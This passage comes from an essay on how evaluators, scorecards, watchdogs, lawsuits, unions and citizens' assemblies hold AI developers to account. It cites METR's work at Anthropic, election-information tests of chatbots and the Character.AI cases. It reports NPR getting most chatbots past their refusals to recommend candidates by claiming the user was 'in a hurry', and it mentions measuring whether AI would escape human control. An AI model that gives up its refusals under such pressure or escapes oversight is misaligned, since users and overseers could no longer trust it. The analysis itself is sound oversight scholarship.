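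The point about authority is right, since Anthropic can end the arrangement. The charge of dependence is harder to settle. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its finding that the August report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would have left that finding out. Still, METR has acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. During the assessment, Anthropic offered a job to one member of METR's team. The employee declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work, but an evaluator can't prevent such offers when the companies it examines want to hire people with the same skills.

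A regulator can come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, a problem economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is normal, because of the imbalance Olson described between a few companies and a large public. Capture can happen without bribes if an official hopes for a job in the industry, or relies on its engineers to explain its products and gradually comes to see the risks as they do.

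Legal authority does not guarantee action either. Silicon Valley Bank's government supervisors had every power that METR lacks. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from them, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. A company may ignore evaluators who can only publish, but supervisors who can punish it may also fail because they hesitate.

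Expert oversight is also small compared with what it oversees. METR's work at Anthropic came to about 27 weeks of one person's time, and Gyges puts METR's whole staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic. *The situation we are in* quotes a METR employee who considers METR and other independent organisations "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. METR can't build tests fast enough or read all the safety claims that developers make. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but evaluators also need to recruit people the AI companies would gladly hire, and to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents that year, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

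### When the experts disagree

Even well-staffed evaluators can disagree. METR's team was not unanimous about how fast Anthropic was improving, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Mowshowitz did not find the result surprising and was surprised that others did. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

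Experts can resolve disagreements more easily when they share a method. Cryptographers, for example, can count the steps an attack requires. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. She thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" developers' safety claims, most of which are too vague to confirm or refute. She argues that evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

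Her argument also applies to the independence of experts. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. If they also publish their evidence, scientists with no stake in the company's success can find mistakes, and a developer has more trouble using a lenient evaluator to hide problems. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. But when a company redacts most of the best evidence, as Anthropic did, outsiders lose much of this protection.

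### Pressure from outside

The cryptographers needed little outside protection because their rivals could check them, but evaluators who work with secrets need other safeguards. METR negotiated one, the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that something was redacted and roughly what it was. Evaluators would be safer still if a company could not retaliate for a critical report by ending their access.

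In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose adding a public interest group as a third party to regulation. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with industry, and have the same right to sue as the regulator. If an official went easy on a company, the group would see it and have a reason to object. For AI models, a legislature might have to limit this access to a few vetted people, since some of the secrets could help criminals or competitors. Industry could capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want other groups to be able to compete for its place.

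Congress could provide some of this pressure without a new law. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should want to see METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. A committee could take evidence in private and ask specialists not chosen by Anthropic to interpret it. Members would not need to understand the index of test scores themselves, but they would need voters to care enough about the answer to make the inquiry worth members' time.

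## Intermediaries who watch on the public's behalf

A congressional committee can subpoena a developer, but its members first have to hear that something is wrong. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways legislators can find out what government agencies are doing. On a "police patrol", they inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, much as Utah's physicians will check a weekly sample of AI prescriptions. With a "fire alarm", they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains.

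McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators preferred fire alarms and had good reason to. A patrol spends most of its time checking work that is in order, and may miss the violations voters care about. With a fire alarm, citizens do the searching and the legislator gets credit for fixing the problem. The theory does not explain the great deal of oversight that Congress does without any complaint. But it suggests a modest job for AI literacy, which is to teach people to raise the alarm.

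Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. An inspector who reads 500 random conversations has only a 5 percent chance of finding it. But if 10 million people have one conversation each, about 1,000 of them get the bad advice. If 2 percent of those people recognise it and know where to complain, they will make 20 complaints, and a course that raised that share to 4 percent would double the number. Spread among fifty state attorneys general, a company help desk and a few newspapers, 20 complaints look unrelated until somebody collects them. A danger that has not hurt anyone yet produces no complaints, so only an inspector can find it.

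People can report a problem with an AI system without knowing how developers train models. They need to notice that something went wrong, suspect that AI played a part, keep a record such as a screenshot, and know who will take the complaint. Suspecting AI is often the hardest step. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may never learn that a scoring system was involved.

Finding the right office to complain to can be difficult too. Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. But complaints about the developers of general-purpose models go to the AI Office, and under Article 89 only companies that build on those models have a formal right to complain. Someone harmed by a chatbot might well need a consumer group or a lawyer to work out where to go.

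### Hygiene grades and AI scorecards

Unlike most complaints, a scorecard can warn people before the harm happens. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, examines eighteen policies that make organisations publish information, and describes an "action cycle" by which disclosure can change a company's conduct. Users have to see the information, understand it and choose differently because of it. The company then has to notice the change, work out the reason and decide to improve. It may instead dispute the score, or improve only what the score measures.

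The cycle resembles the chain from lesson to company, except that an inspector does most of the learning. A diner sees the hygiene grade in a restaurant window when she is deciding where to eat, and she only needs to know that an A is better than a C.

Los Angeles County introduced such grades in January 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that the grades had worked. Inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent.

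Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, has challenged both the grades and this result. For *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), he studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, focusing on San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. In New York, a restaurant's score on one visit poorly predicted its score on the next, and grading diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to disputes over grades.

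*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, re-examines the Los Angeles case using better data on illness. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the county introduced grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. These findings undermine the 20 percent figure. The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector may hesitate to deny an owner an A over a single point.

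Scorecards are harder to make for AI developers, because no inspector can visit a developer's offices and measure its safety the way one takes a temperature. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. An independent panel of experts grades companies on 37 indicators, and a score of 4.0 is an A.

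| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded both times, one improved and four got worse. In what the institute calls existential safety, no company scored above a D+. But the letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02 points.

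These grades are little evidence that disclosure has made developers safer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute found the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but a ranking cannot show why. The index may have had more effect on what companies tell its reviewers. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the index's survey for the first time in the December edition. Answering a survey is a much smaller concession than delaying a model, but it gave the panel information it had lacked.

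The other main scorecard measures openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Scores had risen earlier, when all eight developers that appeared in both of the first two editions improved, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained only one point.

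Part of the later fall comes from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. But the results give little reason to think that customers reward openness. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, yet customers have not left ChatGPT for IBM's models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives.

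One weakness is that users see neither score when they open a chatbot. The scorecards are more likely to reach journalists, investors and purchasing officers, which may be enough if a few of them have money to withhold. A university that refused to contract with any company graded below C would give developers a clearer reason to improve than thousands of users who had vaguely heard of the index.

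### The chatbots and the midterms

Some faults are simple enough for anyone to check, but counting them still requires a watchdog. Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services. The researchers asked common questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

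On these questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. A careful voter could have caught any of these errors by looking up the rule on her state's election website. But she would have had to ask each chatbot many questions to discover that Claude was about three times as likely as ChatGPT to give her a wrong or outdated answer.

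NPR, the American public radio network, brought the study to a national audience the day before the election with *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the story and NPR's own smaller test. All five chatbots in that test first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three prompts. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry".

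The companies' replies varied in how far they addressed the findings. Anthropic objected that part of the study used an interface meant for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers answered that they had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Anthropic also said it had recently updated Claude's instructions to improve responses to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI complained that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Meta mentioned the $30 billion it has spent on safety and security over a decade. SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not reply.

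Any improvement prompted by the NPR story came too late for most voters. Not everything the companies did was a response to Gardner's October results. Six days before those results were published, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now included voting information compiled with state and local election officials.

Other tests also found the problem. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 12 percent of answers to general questions in English as ones that could meaningfully mislead voters, and two answers from the model Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. The States United Democracy Center (2026) saw improvement in nearly 1,000 answers from the previous autumn and winter, but the chatbots sent voters to official state election websites less than half the time. The groups asked different questions and counted errors differently,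 so their percentages do not form a trend.

The evidence of a change is better in Germany. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* credits the watchdog's research with substantially improving Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. AlgorithmWatch is judging its own success, but it identifies a specific product and change. It could do much less about other chatbots because it lacked access to data.

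### Lawyers, attorneys general and a union

Scorecards and tests mostly work by embarrassing companies. People with legal standing can make a company answer in court, and the lawsuits against Character.AI show how much that can add. Character.AI lets users talk to AI characters, some based on fictional figures. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned the extent of the conversations only after his death.

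Garcia sued in October 2024, with lawyers who specialise in cases against technology companies, and other families followed. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed and declined to rule, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In October 2025 Character.AI said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle several of the cases.

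Garcia noticed the harm too late to save her son, but her lawyers turned it into claims about how the company had designed its product, and the court could compel a response. None of this required the public to understand language models. The company withdrew its main product from an entire age group, a much larger concession than the contract language OpenAI added during the ChatGPT boycott. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company by then, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

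Character.AI's bankruptcy, announced in October 2026, raised a second problem, which was that a buyer might acquire users' private conversations along with the company's other assets. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes an objection by officials who can act for all the residents of their states. Few users would have followed the bankruptcy proceedings, let alone paid a lawyer to intervene.

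In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18, but it will receive other users' data along with the platform. The attorneys general therefore seem to have got at most part of what they wanted. The announcement does not establish that their objection caused even that part, since a buyer might also have decided that children's chats would bring more problems than benefits.

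Unions can act before harm occurs. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Its members feared that studios would generate scripts with AI and pay writers less to revise them. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios could not treat AI-generated text as literary or source material, which protected writers' credit and pay. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated.

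The writers recognised the danger because they knew how studios pay for rewriting, which a general course on AI is unlikely to have taught them. They also had leverage over the studios. But the agreement bound the studios, which deploy AI, and did much less to constrain the developers. The guild only reserved its right to argue that using scripts to train AI models was prohibited.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

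A union speaks for its members, while a citizens' assembly is meant to show what the whole public would want if it had time to study a question. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw lots among the people who accept so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members receive balanced briefing material and question experts who disagree with one another. They then discuss the issue in small groups, with a facilitator who tries to keep the most talkative from dominating, and vote on recommendations.

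Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, are similar but don't aim for agreement. Participants answer the same questions before and after the discussions, and researchers can compare their answers with those of people who did not take part. Both methods reduce rational ignorance, because one member of a group of a hundred can influence the result, and organisers often pay members for their time.

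People can change their minds considerably. Eight electricity companies in Texas held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, and the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. State planning rules required the companies to consult their customers, so the results could inform the companies' plans.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI in 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, majorities in each country thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, and could be human-like, provided that users were informed. These views may well have been sincere and considered, but they were also convenient for a company that was building chatbots, and Meta had no obligation to act on views it found less convenient.

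Anthropic tried a simpler method, recruiting 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude (Cohen and Suzor, 2024, *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*). The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, criticises the exercise for giving participants too little context. It blames the organisers rather than the participants for proposals such as "AI should be more convenient". The exercise mainly collected and ranked opinions, so it did not test what people would conclude after proper briefing. The rules influenced only part of the training process, and participants had no say over the rest.

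In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The Odyssean Institute points out that the teams' role was purely advisory and unconnected to OpenAI's decisions about what to release. A full citizens' assembly can cost more. Climate Assembly UK, which Parliament commissioned, cost about £520,000 for 108 members, or roughly £4,800 each. Spending that much to inform so few people makes sense only if somebody with power takes their conclusions seriously.

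Cohen and Suzor doubt that developers will do so voluntarily. The company decides which questions the public may discuss and whether the public's recommendations are feasible. Interviews with people who work on AI suggest that commercial laboratories tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow points, and seldom ask which problems a product should solve. For example, a company could run a good assembly on how polite its chatbot should be without letting participants discuss whether to release it.

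Cohen and Suzor therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge decisions as well as contribute to them. Outsiders can do this only if they have the means to organise, power is not concentrated in one part of the company, and they can get information from independent sources. Cohen and Suzor accept that the right arrangement will vary, and don't offer evidence that any particular one works for AI. A useful first step would be to require a developer to publish a reasoned answer to each of an assembly's recommendations by a fixed date. The developer could still reject a recommendation, but a regulator or court would then have its reasons in writing.

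### Yao's argument for spreading capacity

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) gives a reason for the public to learn about AI even though intermediaries can do so much. Yao imagines AI that performs every task perfectly once people have set the goals. Somebody would still have to decide whether the goals were right, explain why the results should count and answer for them. In one of Yao's examples, an applicant gets a clear and formally correct decision from a public agency but cannot reach anyone able to explain why the rule takes the form it does.

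Yao calls the loss of these abilities "capacity dissolution". It can happen even while visible results improve. If an agency's decisions are nearly always correct, caseworkers get less practice in questioning them and applicants get less practice in appealing. When a decision does need challenging, neither group may remember how to do it. Keeping a few specialists does not solve the problem if most affected people cannot reach them.

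Yao therefore wants to spread capacity among three groups:

- Affected people need a way to get reasons, help and a remedy.
- Intermediaries, such as teachers, doctors, caseworkers and lawyers, need enough independent judgement to avoid becoming rubber stamps.
- Institutions and communities need forums where a challenge can change the decision and people can argue over the standards.

On this view, AI literacy is not enough, because competent users cannot fix a system that gives them no role. But institutions cannot fully replace literacy, since an appeals process does little for people who have never learned to use one.

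Yao's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of lost capacity. It also doesn't specify how much capacity is enough. But it helps explain why some intermediaries had more effect than others. In the case against Character.AI, a parent recognised the harm, lawyers knew how to pursue it and a court could make the company respond. Capable experts produce the AI scorecards, but few users see the grades and no institution has to act on them, so teaching users to read the scorecards would solve only part of the problem.

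Yao's account fits decisions about individuals better than it fits a developer's decision to train a model, because those individuals at least know they have something to appeal. Intermediaries have to look for decisions like the developer's without waiting for an affected person to come forward.

### Money, bias, access and reach

Intermediaries need money, and its source affects which problems they pursue. Lawyers who take a share of the damages will prefer a case with a serious injury to one in which a million people each lost a few dollars. Watchdogs funded by grants have to pursue problems that interest their donors. Cohen and Suzor observe that civil society groups often lack both technical expertise and resources, and argue that companies wanting their participation would have to cover the full costs of taking part. That would help the groups participate, but it could make them depend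 on the companies they criticise.

Many intermediaries also have causes of their own. The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The institute says the reviewers for its index include Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the researcher who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. A developer that considers extinction risk exaggerated will therefore discount a poor grade for existential safety. Readers need not discount it too, but they should look at the separate grades for, say, current harms and information sharing before relying on the total.

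The election study has a narrower problem. Its questions about attacks on candidates covered only attacks on Democrats, so they cannot show whether chatbots treat the two parties alike. Anyone can still check whether a chatbot gave the right registration deadline by comparing its answer with the official one.

Even groups with no political aims have difficulty getting access. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index submitted reports on their models. The researchers had to prepare the other six, including Anthropic's. Like evaluators such as METR, they also face competition for staff. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's two leads, started working at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this, and add that they had finalized the scores by then and that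 a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

Protection also reaches people unequally. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and an attorney general in one state has no duty to residents of another. Garcia was a lawyer, and a parent without her training might have taken longer to find help. In the election study, AI services refused or failed to answer 32 percent of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Only 15 percent of the citations to official sources in their Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

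Data & Society's planned workshops for local trainers may help more people find the right office. But a regulator that relies on complaints will still hear most from people with the time, language skills and confidence to complain. It should therefore send inspectors to places that produce few complaints, because people there may be doing well or may not know whom to call.
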